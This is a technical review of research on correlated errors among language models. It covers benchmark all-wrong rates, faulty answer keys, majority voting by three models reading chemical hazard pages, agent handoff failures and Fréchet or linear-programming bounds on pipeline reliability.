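The simple copula gives every pair of models the same correlation, which could explain why its predictions are too low. Chen therefore fitted a version with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs. It predicted that 2.3% of the problems on the first mathematics test would be missed by every model. The Clayton copula, a different kind that lets extreme failures cluster more strongly, predicted 2.6%. The three copulas thus predicted about seven to nine such problems out of 330, but there were 17.

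The proposed explanation is that a few questions are too hard for every model, much as a shared cause disables every component in the beta-factor model. Suppose every model misses the same 5% of questions and each independently misses 20% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2² = 8.8% of questions. Ten models are all wrong on almost exactly 5%, and adding more models does not reduce this. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs would predict only about 0.2% for ten models, because it gives each model some chance of being right on even the hardest question.

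The mathematics data show a milder form of this pattern. When Chen drew random groups from the pool, the copula was accurate for pairs but increasingly underestimated the rate as the groups grew. For all 67 models, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. This may explain why Turkmen and colleagues report that a Gaussian copula captures real models' errors well, since they wanted to choose only a few models from a pool and the copula is much more accurate for small groups. Even under their model, voting has a limit. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would still give the wrong answer on about 12% of true-or-false questions.

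The science results come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Of the 79 questions with complete free-response results, none was missed by every model in multiple-choice form, but ten were missed by every model once Chen removed the options. The subject matter was identical, so the difference came from the format.

Guessing probably accounts for much of it. If 18 models each guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a question only about 0.6% of the time. Some of the right answers that keep the all-wrong rate low on multiple-choice tests are therefore lucky guesses, and no router could predict which model would guess correctly. Chen treats the whole 15-point gap between the best model and the ceiling on the multiple-choice test as disagreement that a router could in principle exploit, which is likely too generous.

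### Could the answer keys be wrong?

The finding comes from a preprint by one author at the company Kaikaku, and it relies on few events. If the copula's prediction of 2.3% were right, chance would produce 17 or more problems that every model gets wrong in only about one test in 500. The programming result is much weaker. With a separate correlation for each pair of models, the copula predicts about three problems that all 18 models get wrong, and chance would produce five or more about one time in six. The two mathematics tests use the same kind of problem, so the second adds limited support.

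A question with a faulty answer key would look like one that no model can answer, because the grader would mark every correct answer wrong. According to *ASyMOB* (2025), mathematics benchmarks have up to 5–10% labelling and formatting errors. In one example, the stored answer to an algebra problem is "½, √x" instead of "½√x", and the stray comma stops an automatic grader from recognising a correct answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the key gives nine instead of six.

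If ten of the 17 problems had faulty answer keys, seven would remain, about as many as the copulas predict. Removing the ten would also lower the fitted correlations, however, so some gap might persist. Ten faulty keys among 330 problems is an error rate of 3%, well within the range for mathematics benchmarks. Chen reports no check of the keys for these 17 problems, although one person could probably check them in a day.

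Some evidence suggests that wrong keys are rarer than this in the collection from which MATH-500 comes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. They tested 114 models on 20,986 questions, including about 4,900 multiple-choice versions of problems from that collection, and their method flagged only 21 of those. Every generative model missed another 27 questions across all the benchmarks. Even if all 27 came from this collection, the suspect questions would make up about 1% of it, or three or four in 330. But the models answered these problems with a letter, so they could not lose marks for how they wrote an expression. The audit therefore provides little evidence about formatting faults, which could still have affected Chen's grader.

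The graders are a second concern. Chen found that an earlier grading program had misread long-winded answers and understated the accuracy of one model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 percentage points. Chen then wrote a new grader and rescored all the stored answers. The best model's score on the first mathematics test, 83.6%, is still surprisingly low, since the paper lists that benchmark as saturated, meaning that leading models score near the maximum. The pool left out dedicated reasoning models, which may explain part of this.

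The programming test is best protected against both problems. Chen kept a programming problem only if the grader accepted a known correct solution, which left 63 of 140, and ran each model's program on a median of 20 test cases. The time limit was three times the official one so that slow but correct programs could pass. Every model still failed the same five problems, though the test cases were not the official judge's full set.

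Five language models judged each answer to the free-response science questions by majority vote, and none judged its own answers. If a correct mark instead required all the judges to agree, all the models would miss the same 19 of the 79 questions, and if one judge's approval were enough, they would all miss the same three. The rate of shared failure is above zero under every rule, but it could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

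### Which models share their errors

There is broader evidence that models fail together than there is for the size of the copula's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants, and measures how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the leaderboard of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

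On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture did so about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging. Faulty answer keys could also contribute to this agreement, since Land and Bikel find bad keys by looking for accurate models that agree on a "wrong" answer. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

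Agreement on a wrong answer matters most when models vote or judge each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the rest. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their errors as correct whenever it made the same ones. Such agreement doesn't affect the ceiling on routers, because a question counts towards the all-wrong rate even if all 67 models give different wrong answers.

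The test with job applicants comes closer to an all-wrong rate. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since 20 careful employers would all turn down an applicant who was clearly unsuitable.

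A developer who wants models that fail on different questions would like to find them before collecting thousands of graded answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (September 2026) tried to do this by comparing how models write. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saves by storing two models' responses together. The more patterns two texts share, the less space they need as a pair. They then shuffled the bytes that encode the text and removed the part of the difference between models that the shuffled texts could predict, which left differences in how the models order their text.

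They compared this measure with shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Their baseline used the answers of the other 36 models to account for tempting wrong options. Pairs of models shared fewer errors when their writing differed more. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six the interval for the individual benchmark included zero. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large in the group of pairs with the most different writing as in the group with the most similar writing.

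This correlation is too weak for a developer to learn much from it about any one pair. It also depends on the correction for shuffled text. With the uncorrected compression measure, the correlation was reversed, and pairs that differed more shared slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a pool chosen by their method votes better. Their measure also can't give the all-wrong rate of a larger pool, because it describes only pairs.

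## Three models voting on chemical hazard statements

A developer who has several models vote needs to know the failure probability of the whole system. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) calculated this probability for three models from separate tests of each one, then compared it with the vote's actual results.

The models work on pages from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Each page lists a substance's hazard statements, which are standard warnings with codes such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid. In the original pipeline, one AI agent finds the page, a second turns it into images, and a third reads the images and returns the codes. An answer is correct only if it contains exactly the codes ECHA lists.

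Tunctürk and colleagues replaced the third agent with three models and a voter, an arrangement engineers call triple modular redundancy. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba that a company can run on its own computers. The voter keeps every code that a majority of the models report.

Each model read saved copies of the pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, ten times each. The researchers excluded three of these 270 calls because Gemini's service kept returning errors. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini made 7 and Qwen made 30.

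### From test counts to a range

GPT-5-mini had no observed failures, but that doesn't mean it never fails. To estimate failure probabilities from the counts, Tunctürk and colleagues used HIP-LLM (short for "hierarchical imprecise probability"), the method Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed for single models.

The assessor first divides the demands into subdomains, groups of tasks that are about equally difficult. Here, one subdomain contained the two substances with one hazard statement, and the other contained the seven with more than one. All 37 mistakes were in the second group.

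Within a subdomain, the prior works like a number of imaginary earlier runs. Suppose it has the weight of ν runs, of which a share μ succeeded. After n real runs with f failures, the average of the posterior failure probability is

((1 − μ)ν + f) / (ν + n)

The prior counts as five runs, two of them failures. GPT-5-mini had no failures in its 20 runs in the first group, so its estimated failure rate there is 2/25, or 8%. It also had none in its 70 runs in the second group, where the estimate is 2/75, or 2.7%. The first group's estimate is higher only because the prior has more weight when there are fewer runs.

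In HIP-LLM, the assessor gives μ and ν each a probability distribution rather than a fixed value, and the results from both subdomains update it. Because the subdomains share μ and ν, failures in one raise the estimate for the other. No model failed on a single-statement substance, but the highest estimates for that group were 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, 11.5% for Gemini and 13.7% for Qwen, which ranks the models in the same order as their failures on the other substances. Sharing μ and ν makes an estimate based on few observations more stable, provided that both kinds of task draw on the same skill. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat coding in Python and coding in C++ as related in this way, and coding and law as unrelated, but they leave the choice to the assessor.

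The assessor also has to choose the distributions of μ and ν, and HIP-LLM allows a set of choices instead of one. For the coin that showed 3 heads in 10 tosses, if the prior may be worth anything from one to three heads and from one to three tails, the posterior average lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues print 31% to 38%, which leaves out the most lopsided priors in the set.)

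Tunctürk and colleagues tried 32 priors from the method's default set and kept the lowest and highest posterior averages. Before any testing, the default set allows an expected success rate anywhere from 8% to 92%. An assessor with experience of similar models could probably defend a narrower range.

A range obtained this way shows how much the choice of prior matters. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the chance that the test runs were unusually easy or hard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true reliability was 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct operational profile, the posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, all below the true value. A 90% interval that also allowed for sampling error ran from 54.5% to 61.0% and contained the true value. Their results for larger samples are hard to use because, with the correct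 profile, the printed medians fall outside the printed 90% interval, which is impossible.

The last step is to average the subdomains according to how often each occurs in use. Those shares are uncertain too. If m of the M requests in a usage log belong to a subdomain, Tunctürk and colleagues put its expected share between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight of the prior. With s = 2, a log with 2 single-statement substances in 10 gives a share of 17% to 33%, while 200 in 1,000 gives 20.0% to 20.2%.

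They had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of requests would be for substances with a single hazard statement. Letting this share vary from 5% to 35% widened the voting system's range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Even a log would have been hard to use, because the number of hazard statements is part of what the pipeline has to find out. An operator can't sort incoming requests by that number and would need a substitute, such as molecule size.

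### From three models to one system

To combine the models, Tunctürk and colleagues drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. In this one, the failures of the three models lead to the event "at least two models fail". The system fails if that event occurs or if the voter itself fails. With v for the voter's failure probability and m for the probability that at least two models fail, the network gives

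P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) · m

If the models fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

m = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The last term is there because the first three count the case in which all the models fail three times over.

The researchers adapted the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. A common cause disables all three models with probability c = γ · p_min, where p_min is the failure probability of the best model. Otherwise, each model fails independently with probability (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is its overall failure probability.

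Counting any two failed models as a failed vote slightly overestimates the failure rate, because the models vote on each code separately. If one model omits the code for flammability and another omits the code for eye irritation, each code still gets two votes and the final answer is right.

The highest estimates for substances with several statements were 2.60% for GPT-5-mini, 12.91% for Gemini and 43.69% for Qwen. Taking γ as 0 and v as 0.1%, the calculation runs

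m = 0.00336 + 0.01136 + 0.05640 − 0.00293 = 0.06819

P(system fails) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.06819 = 0.0691

The same steps give 0.0336 for single-statement substances. Weighting the two results by the declared profile gives 0.2 × 0.0336 + 0.8 × 0.0691 = 0.0620, or 6.20%. Repeating the calculation with the lowest estimates gives 3.57%. No other combinations need checking, because raising any model's failure probability can only raise the system's. The system's reliability envelope is therefore 3.57% to 6.20%.

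| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Failure probability per demand | Chance of ten demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05 to 3.61% | 69 to 99.5% |
| Gemini alone | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.22 to 12.63% | 26 to 42% |
| Qwen alone | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.90 to 37.69% | 0.9 to 1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.57 to 6.20% | 53 to 70% |
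| Vote, fitted to the observed votes | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.20 to 4.99% | 60 to 89% |

The vote is far more reliable than Gemini or Qwen alone, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini and quite possibly worse. According to the formula, with a perfect voter and independent failures, a vote among three models beats its best member only if the best member's odds of failing exceed the product of the other two models' odds. On substances with several statements, Gemini's odds were 7 to 62 and Qwen's were 30 to 40. The product of these odds corresponds to a failure probability of 7.8%. GPT-5-mini would have to fail more often than that for the other two to correct it more often than they wrongly outvoted it, and its highest estimated failure rate is 2.6%.

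In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models also did worse than the best single model. Voting is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, since it protects against picking Qwen. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing any voting system with its best member rather than its average one.

Raising the common-cause fraction, γ, from 0 to 50% increased the upper estimate only from 6.20% to 6.64%, and γ = 100% gave 7.23%. These small increases aren't very reassuring, because the formula applies γ to the best model's failure probability, which is already small, and because about nine-tenths of the increase between 0 and 50% comes from single-statement substances, on which no model failed.

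The dependence between Gemini and Qwen matters most, and γ barely accounts for it. At the highest estimated failure rates, both models would fail on 5.6% of substances with several statements if their failures were independent. The Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 12.9%. At the top of that range, Qwen would fail every time Gemini did, and the vote would be no more reliable than Gemini alone.

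### A voter that can fail

The voter's failure probability adds almost in full to the system's, and adding models can't reduce it. If the voter fails on 5% of demands, the system's range is 8.30% to 10.80%, compared with 8.22% to 12.63% for Gemini alone, so the system loses most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. At 10%, the range is 13.12% to 15.50%, and Gemini alone would be the better choice.

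The main calculation assumes that the voter fails 0.1% of the time, a figure nobody measured. It may not be too high, even for a short program that counts codes, because the study's only failed vote came from the way the votes were combined. Gemini's service did not respond during one of the runs on acetone, so the voter carried on with the other two models, as designed. A majority of two requires both, so when Qwen omitted a code, the voter dropped it, even though GPT-5-mini had reported it correctly.

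The Bayesian network leaves out this fallback. When all three models are working, it takes two failures for the system to go wrong. If one model is missing, a single failure is enough, so the system loses its redundancy and behaves something like a chain.

A rough calculation suggests that the omission is serious. Gemini's service failed on 3 of 90 calls, and Qwen omitted a code in 43% of runs on substances with several statements. If these events are independent, the fallback alone would cause failures on about 1.4% of demands in that group, fourteen times the failure probability assumed for the voter. Three lost calls are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but an operator could easily measure it from service logs. The operator could also change the rule so that the system declines to answer, or relies on the strongest model, when a call is lost.

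Tunctürk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, sending disagreements to a human reviewer, whom they would add to the network as another component with a failure probability. In their data, 37 of the 90 rounds had one wrong answer and none had more. The reviewer would have had to check about 40% of the rounds, mostly because of Qwen's errors.

### Why the match is not a prediction

The range calculated from the separate models, 3.57% to 6.20%, overlaps the range fitted to the observed votes, 1.20% to 4.99%. This is mildly encouraging, but the votes came from the same 267 answers as the tests of the separate models. If the nine pages happened to be easy, both ranges would be too low and would still agree. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore call the comparison a consistency check. A prediction would have to cover substances not used in the estimates.

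The fitted range is lower because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same round. If their failures were independent, we would expect about three such rounds among the 70 on substances with several statements. This is weak evidence that the two models have usefully different weaknesses, because the failures clustered in a few substances. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and all thirty of Qwen's came from three others, on which it failed every time.

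If Gemini's one difficult substance had been drawn at random from the seven, it would have missed Qwen's three with probability 4/7. So the lack of overlap is slightly more likely than not to arise by chance. Had the substance been one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed in seven more rounds, or 8 of 70 in total, and the fitted range would have ended up well above the calculated one. (When Gemini failed it returned no codes at all, so the voter could not have recovered the code that Qwen omitted.)

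Clustering also makes the 267 answers much weaker evidence than 267 independent answers would be. Qwen either failed all ten runs on a substance or succeeded on all ten, so the nine repeats added no information about how it would perform on new substances. Repeated runs do show whether a model's answer varies, which a single run cannot.

A standard formula expresses the loss. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average as

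n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten runs with a correlation of 1 count as one run, so Qwen's 70 runs on substances with several statements are worth seven. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective size of their whole sample somewhere between 9 and 267, but the Bayesian calculation treats all 267 answers as independent.

They therefore repeated the analysis with one result per substance, counting a substance as a failure if the model failed on most of its runs. The models kept their order, but the ranges became enormous:

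| System | One result per run | One result per substance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05 to 3.61% | 0.4 to 33.5% |
| Gemini alone | 8.22 to 12.63% | 11.9 to 41.8% |
| Qwen alone | 33.90 to 37.69% | 32.7 to 56.4% |
| Vote, calculated | 3.57 to 6.20% | 4.8 to 40.7% |

The second column represents the uncertainty better. Its intervals are too wide to distinguish the vote from the best model, or even to rule out that GPT-5-mini fails on a third of demands. Much of the width comes from the broad default priors, which matter a great deal with only nine results to update them. Testing 90 substances once each would have taken the same number of calls and given the researchers far more information.

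The same mistake can change a conclusion when several models grade the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges, made from five models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula above they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of 100 items and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. In one category of questions, 28% of panels gave a result that was significant when each vote was counted as a separate observation but not when each item was counted as one.

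Results can also depend on one another when a conversation carries over from task to task. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) extends HIP-LLM to such sessions by adding a hidden Markov model, in which the unobserved state of the conversation changes from task to task and affects the chance of failure. The chemical test had no memory between calls, and its dependence came entirely from reusing the same nine pages.

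The choice of pages limits the result too. The researchers picked the substances for convenience. The classifications are public, so the models may have learned some of them in training. The researchers used a prompt instructing the models not to use general chemical knowledge, but nobody can enforce that. A model that learned acetone's codes in training could score well without reading the page, then fail on an obscure substance.

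### Different models reading the same page

In the study, all three models received the same saved copy of the correct page, so the study's figures exclude errors in finding the page. In the working pipeline, one agent finds the page and another turns it into images before the three models see it. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong substance, the three models will agree on the wrong codes even if they read it perfectly. If the pipeline opened the wrong page on 3% of demands, for example, the range for the vote's failure rate would rise from 3.57–6.20% to about 6.5–9.0%, and adding more models would not remove that increase.

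*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses this problem for groups of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. It counts the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to get a bad change approved. If three of five reviewers must approve, and one outdated data feed reaches three of them, the count is one. Adding a sixth reviewer while still requiring three approvals can't raise the count, because the same three reviewers can still approve the change.

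In one example, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while network records and the database's own log show active users. Three different models given only the monitoring report cannot discover the mistake. Three copies of one model, each given a different source, could reject the deletion by two votes to one.

Voting can even make a shared fault worse, as it does on Eckhardt and Lee's hardest inputs. If faulty evidence independently misleads each of three reviewers 94% of the time, the majority is wrong 99% of the time.

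He and Yu simulated both arrangements with groups of three that decided by majority vote. The group approved 97% of unsafe changes when different models shared one faulty source, and 7% when copies of one model had separate sources, only one of them faulty. This contrast follows from how they programmed the simulation. It used no language models, and the comparison excluded faults that all copies of a model would share. He and Yu prepared 120 realistic tasks for testing real models but have not reported any results.

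In experiments, real models given the same evidence often made closely linked errors, though not always. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents playing an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic judged whether a text supported a claim. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's was at least 0.67 on all four datasets and reached 0.93 on one. The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's was lower on two of the datasets, at 0.29 and 0.38. This lower correlation helped less than it could have, because the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could veto anything, so the other two could settle the outcome by themselves.

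Those agents differed in the roles they played. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a model from a different company did not make errors more independent. With the evidence held fixed, a judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger Qwen judge had the most similar errors of any two different models in the study. The researchers had expected the Gemma judge to share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model would.

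Hossain and colleagues found a stronger link among leading models. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for each item's difficulty for the smaller models barely changed this correlation. The experiment can't show whether the cause was the wording of the responses, similar training or mistakes in the reference answers.

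Smaller models made different errors from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the combined group did best, with 71.3%. Adding models whose errors are more independent therefore helps only if those models are accurate enough, which Gemini and Qwen were not when combined with GPT-5-mini.

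For the chemical pipeline, a second agent that looks up each substance separately would probably help more than a fourth model reading the same page. It could catch a wrong page, unless both agents rely on the same faulty search result.

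## Two agents in a handoff, and bounds that assume no independence

Developers often ask one agent to check or finish another agent's work, and the two are often copies of the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, counted how often both agents in such a pair fail on the same task. The first author's earlier paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), calculated a chain's reliability by multiplying its agents' success rates, which assumes that the agents fail independently. The new experiment, from August, tests that assumption. The new paper then derives a lower limit on a chain's reliability that holds however the agents' failures are linked.

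### Eighteen thousand missions

The researchers wrote programs that generate small retail and finance tasks, which they call missions. An agent may have to total an order, apply a refund policy or check a transaction against a limit. The first agent passes its output to the second, and each agent has to satisfy a fixed set of rules. Ordinary code scored the answers, so a language model's grading errors could not affect the scores.

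The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b, a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral. The second ran the same model, a smaller Mistral model called ministral-8b, or Google's gemma-3-12b. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions. The researchers preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting the results.

| Second agent | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Neither failed | Share of failures in common | Odds ratio |
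|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

With two copies of one model, the first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions. In fact, both failed on 36.3%, which is 90% of the missions on which at least one failed.

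The share of failures in common is a poor measure for comparing the pairings because it also depends on how often each agent fails. Ministral-8b failed on 51% of missions, including 757 on which the first agent had succeeded, and these bring its share below that of Google's model. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to failure rates, divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Using a different model for the second agent cut the ratio from 784 to 131 or 107, and the difference between those two is small enough to be chance.

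The researchers had predicted that the link would weaken if the two agents used different models, and weaken further if those models came from different vendors. The first prediction held here and in two smaller tests with other arrangements of agents, but the second did not hold consistently. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but Kendall's τ, the statistic they had registered, was also highest for the same-model pair and did not support the vendor prediction.

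Buying models from different vendors clearly doesn't make their errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. A comparison of one model from each vendor can't show that vendors never matter, and Kim and colleagues found extra agreement within companies when they compared hundreds of models.

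### Inherited mistakes and shared ones

In a handoff, error propagation would link the failures even if the two agents had nothing in common.

The smaller tests show that copies of a model also fail together without a handoff. In one, three agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, and two copies of mistral-small shared about 83% of their failures. The researchers varied the model for only one agent and kept the other two as copies of mistral-small. The link between those two agents' failures stayed the same whichever model the third agent used, so a change in the tasks or the servers is unlikely to have caused the main result.

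Propagation probably matters a lot too. In another test of 1,901 missions, the first agent ran Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and failed on only 1.7%. Mistral-small, working second, failed on 5.9%, compared with 37.2% when it followed a copy of itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not try to separate how much of the link comes from inherited mistakes and how much from shared ones, so the 90% figure should not be used to judge two agents that work separately.

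Shared mistakes may reflect hard tasks more than similar models. All the missions came from six generators. If most models fail at a few kinds of mission, any two agents will fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. The researchers don't report failures by kind of mission, which would help to settle this. They also limited every answer to 160 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In another test with these settings, a model from Meta returned 1,352 empty responses. If the limit also cut off answers from the other models, it was a common cause of failure.

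*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) separated difficulty from similarity, using stronger models and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for hints. Copies of a language model read the opening moves and judged which convention each teammate was using.

For teammates who had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention, one copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Three copies were all wrong 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus. If the errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. A single copy of Opus was wrong about a third as often as a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus were all wrong more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini.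 Three copies of Opus gave about as much protection as 1.1 independent observers of the same accuracy.

Most of the link came from difficulty. A statistical model that used only how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each language model was predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Copies of Opus failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted, while copies of GPT-5.4-mini showed no excess. Teams of different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, slightly less than copies of Opus. Teams drawn from three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini were also all wrong 7.5% of the time, so adding a second vendor again made no visible difference.

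The handoff experiment has other limits. It is reported in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the first author works for the company that develops the software it evaluates. The replacement models differed from mistral-small in ability as well as identity, and the researchers ran the pairings one after another on a single day. The missions are synthetic, and the agents failed on almost 40% of them, a far higher rate than most operators would accept. The finding that copies fail together is well supported by other work, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

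### Which way the product is wrong

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of missions and both fail on 8%. Then the first fails alone on 2%, the second fails alone on 2%, and both succeed on the remaining 88%.

A chain that needs both agents succeeds 88% of the time, while multiplying the success rates gives 81%. A redundant pair that needs only one agent fails 8% of the time, while multiplying the failure rates gives 1%. Both products are off by seven percentage points, because both errors equal the covariance of the two agents' results:

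P(both succeed) − p₁p₂ = P(both fail) − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = Cov

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities.

The handoff is a chain, so multiplying the agents' success rates makes it look less reliable than it is. The two copies of mistral-small both succeeded on the same mission 59.7% of the time, while the product of their individual success rates is 38.1%. Multiplying is dangerous when one of two agents with such strongly linked failures is counted as a backup for the other, because the product of their failure rates makes the pair look more reliable than it is.

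### Guarantees from separate success rates

An operator who doesn't want to assume independence can use the Fréchet bounds. For a chain of m agents with success probabilities p₁ to p_m, they become

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m)

The lower bound comes from adding the agents' separate failure probabilities. The chance that at least one agent fails can't exceed this sum, and it equals the sum if no two agents ever fail on the same mission.

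For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed success rate for the chain is zero. In 100 missions, each agent fails 25 times. The first could fail on missions 1 to 25, the second on 26 to 50, the third on 51 to 75 and the fourth on 76 to 100. Every mission would then have one failure, so the chain would never succeed. If all four failed on the same 25 missions instead, the chain would succeed 75% of the time, even though each agent's success rate would be the same.

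The floor is zero whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or lower, so a chain of ten agents needs an average above 90% for the floor to be above zero. With very reliable agents, the floor is close to the product. For example, four agents at 99% have a floor of 96% and a product of 96.1%.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an invented example of a caregiving robot with three layers that succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. A task needs all three, so it succeeds at least 77% of the time however the failures are linked, and 78.7% of the time if the layers are independent. If engineers also know that the second layer succeeds 94% of the time when the first has succeeded, and that the third succeeds 96% of the time when both have, they can calculate the task's success rate as 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%. This calculation is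 exact and doesn't assume independence, but the engineers must have observed the layers working together.

When any one of several redundant agents is enough, the group's guaranteed success rate is only that of its best agent. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could all fail on the same 25% of tasks, and adding a hundred more such agents would not rule that out.

### The worst case that fits the records

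Records of agents working on the same missions can raise the lower bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues use three steps to turn such records into a guarantee, which they call a certificate.

They begin by counting how often groups of agents succeed together. Four agents have four individual success rates, six for pairs and four for groups of three.

They then put a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval around each rate. These intervals come from the exact probabilities of each possible count, so they stay valid in small samples. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are right at once, they divide the 5% chance of error among them. With ten rates, each interval may be wrong only 0.5% of the time, which makes it wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

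Finally, they find the lowest success rate that the intervals allow. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 patterns. A computer looks for probabilities for these patterns that add up to 1, agree with every interval and make the chance that all four succeed as small as possible. The constraints and the goal are all simple sums of these probabilities, so linear programming finds the true minimum. If the intervals are right, the real probabilities meet the same constraints, so the real success rate cannot be below this minimum.

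Three agents are few enough to solve by hand. Suppose each succeeds on 90% of missions and each pair succeeds together on 88%, as in the earlier example, and ignore sampling error for now. Let x be the probability that all three succeed. The other patterns then have these probabilities:

- two particular agents succeed and the third fails: 0.88 − x
- one particular agent succeeds and the other two fail: 0.90 − 2(0.88 − x) − x = x − 0.86
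- all three fail: 0.94 − x

No probability can be negative, so x must be between 0.86 and 0.88. The chain therefore succeeds 86% to 88% of the time. Without the records for pairs, the range would be 70% to 90%. Assuming independence gives 72.9%, which is far too low.

The two ends of the range correspond to different ways of failing:

| Outcome | Chain at its worst | Chain at its best |
|---|---|---|
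| All three succeed | 86% | 88% |
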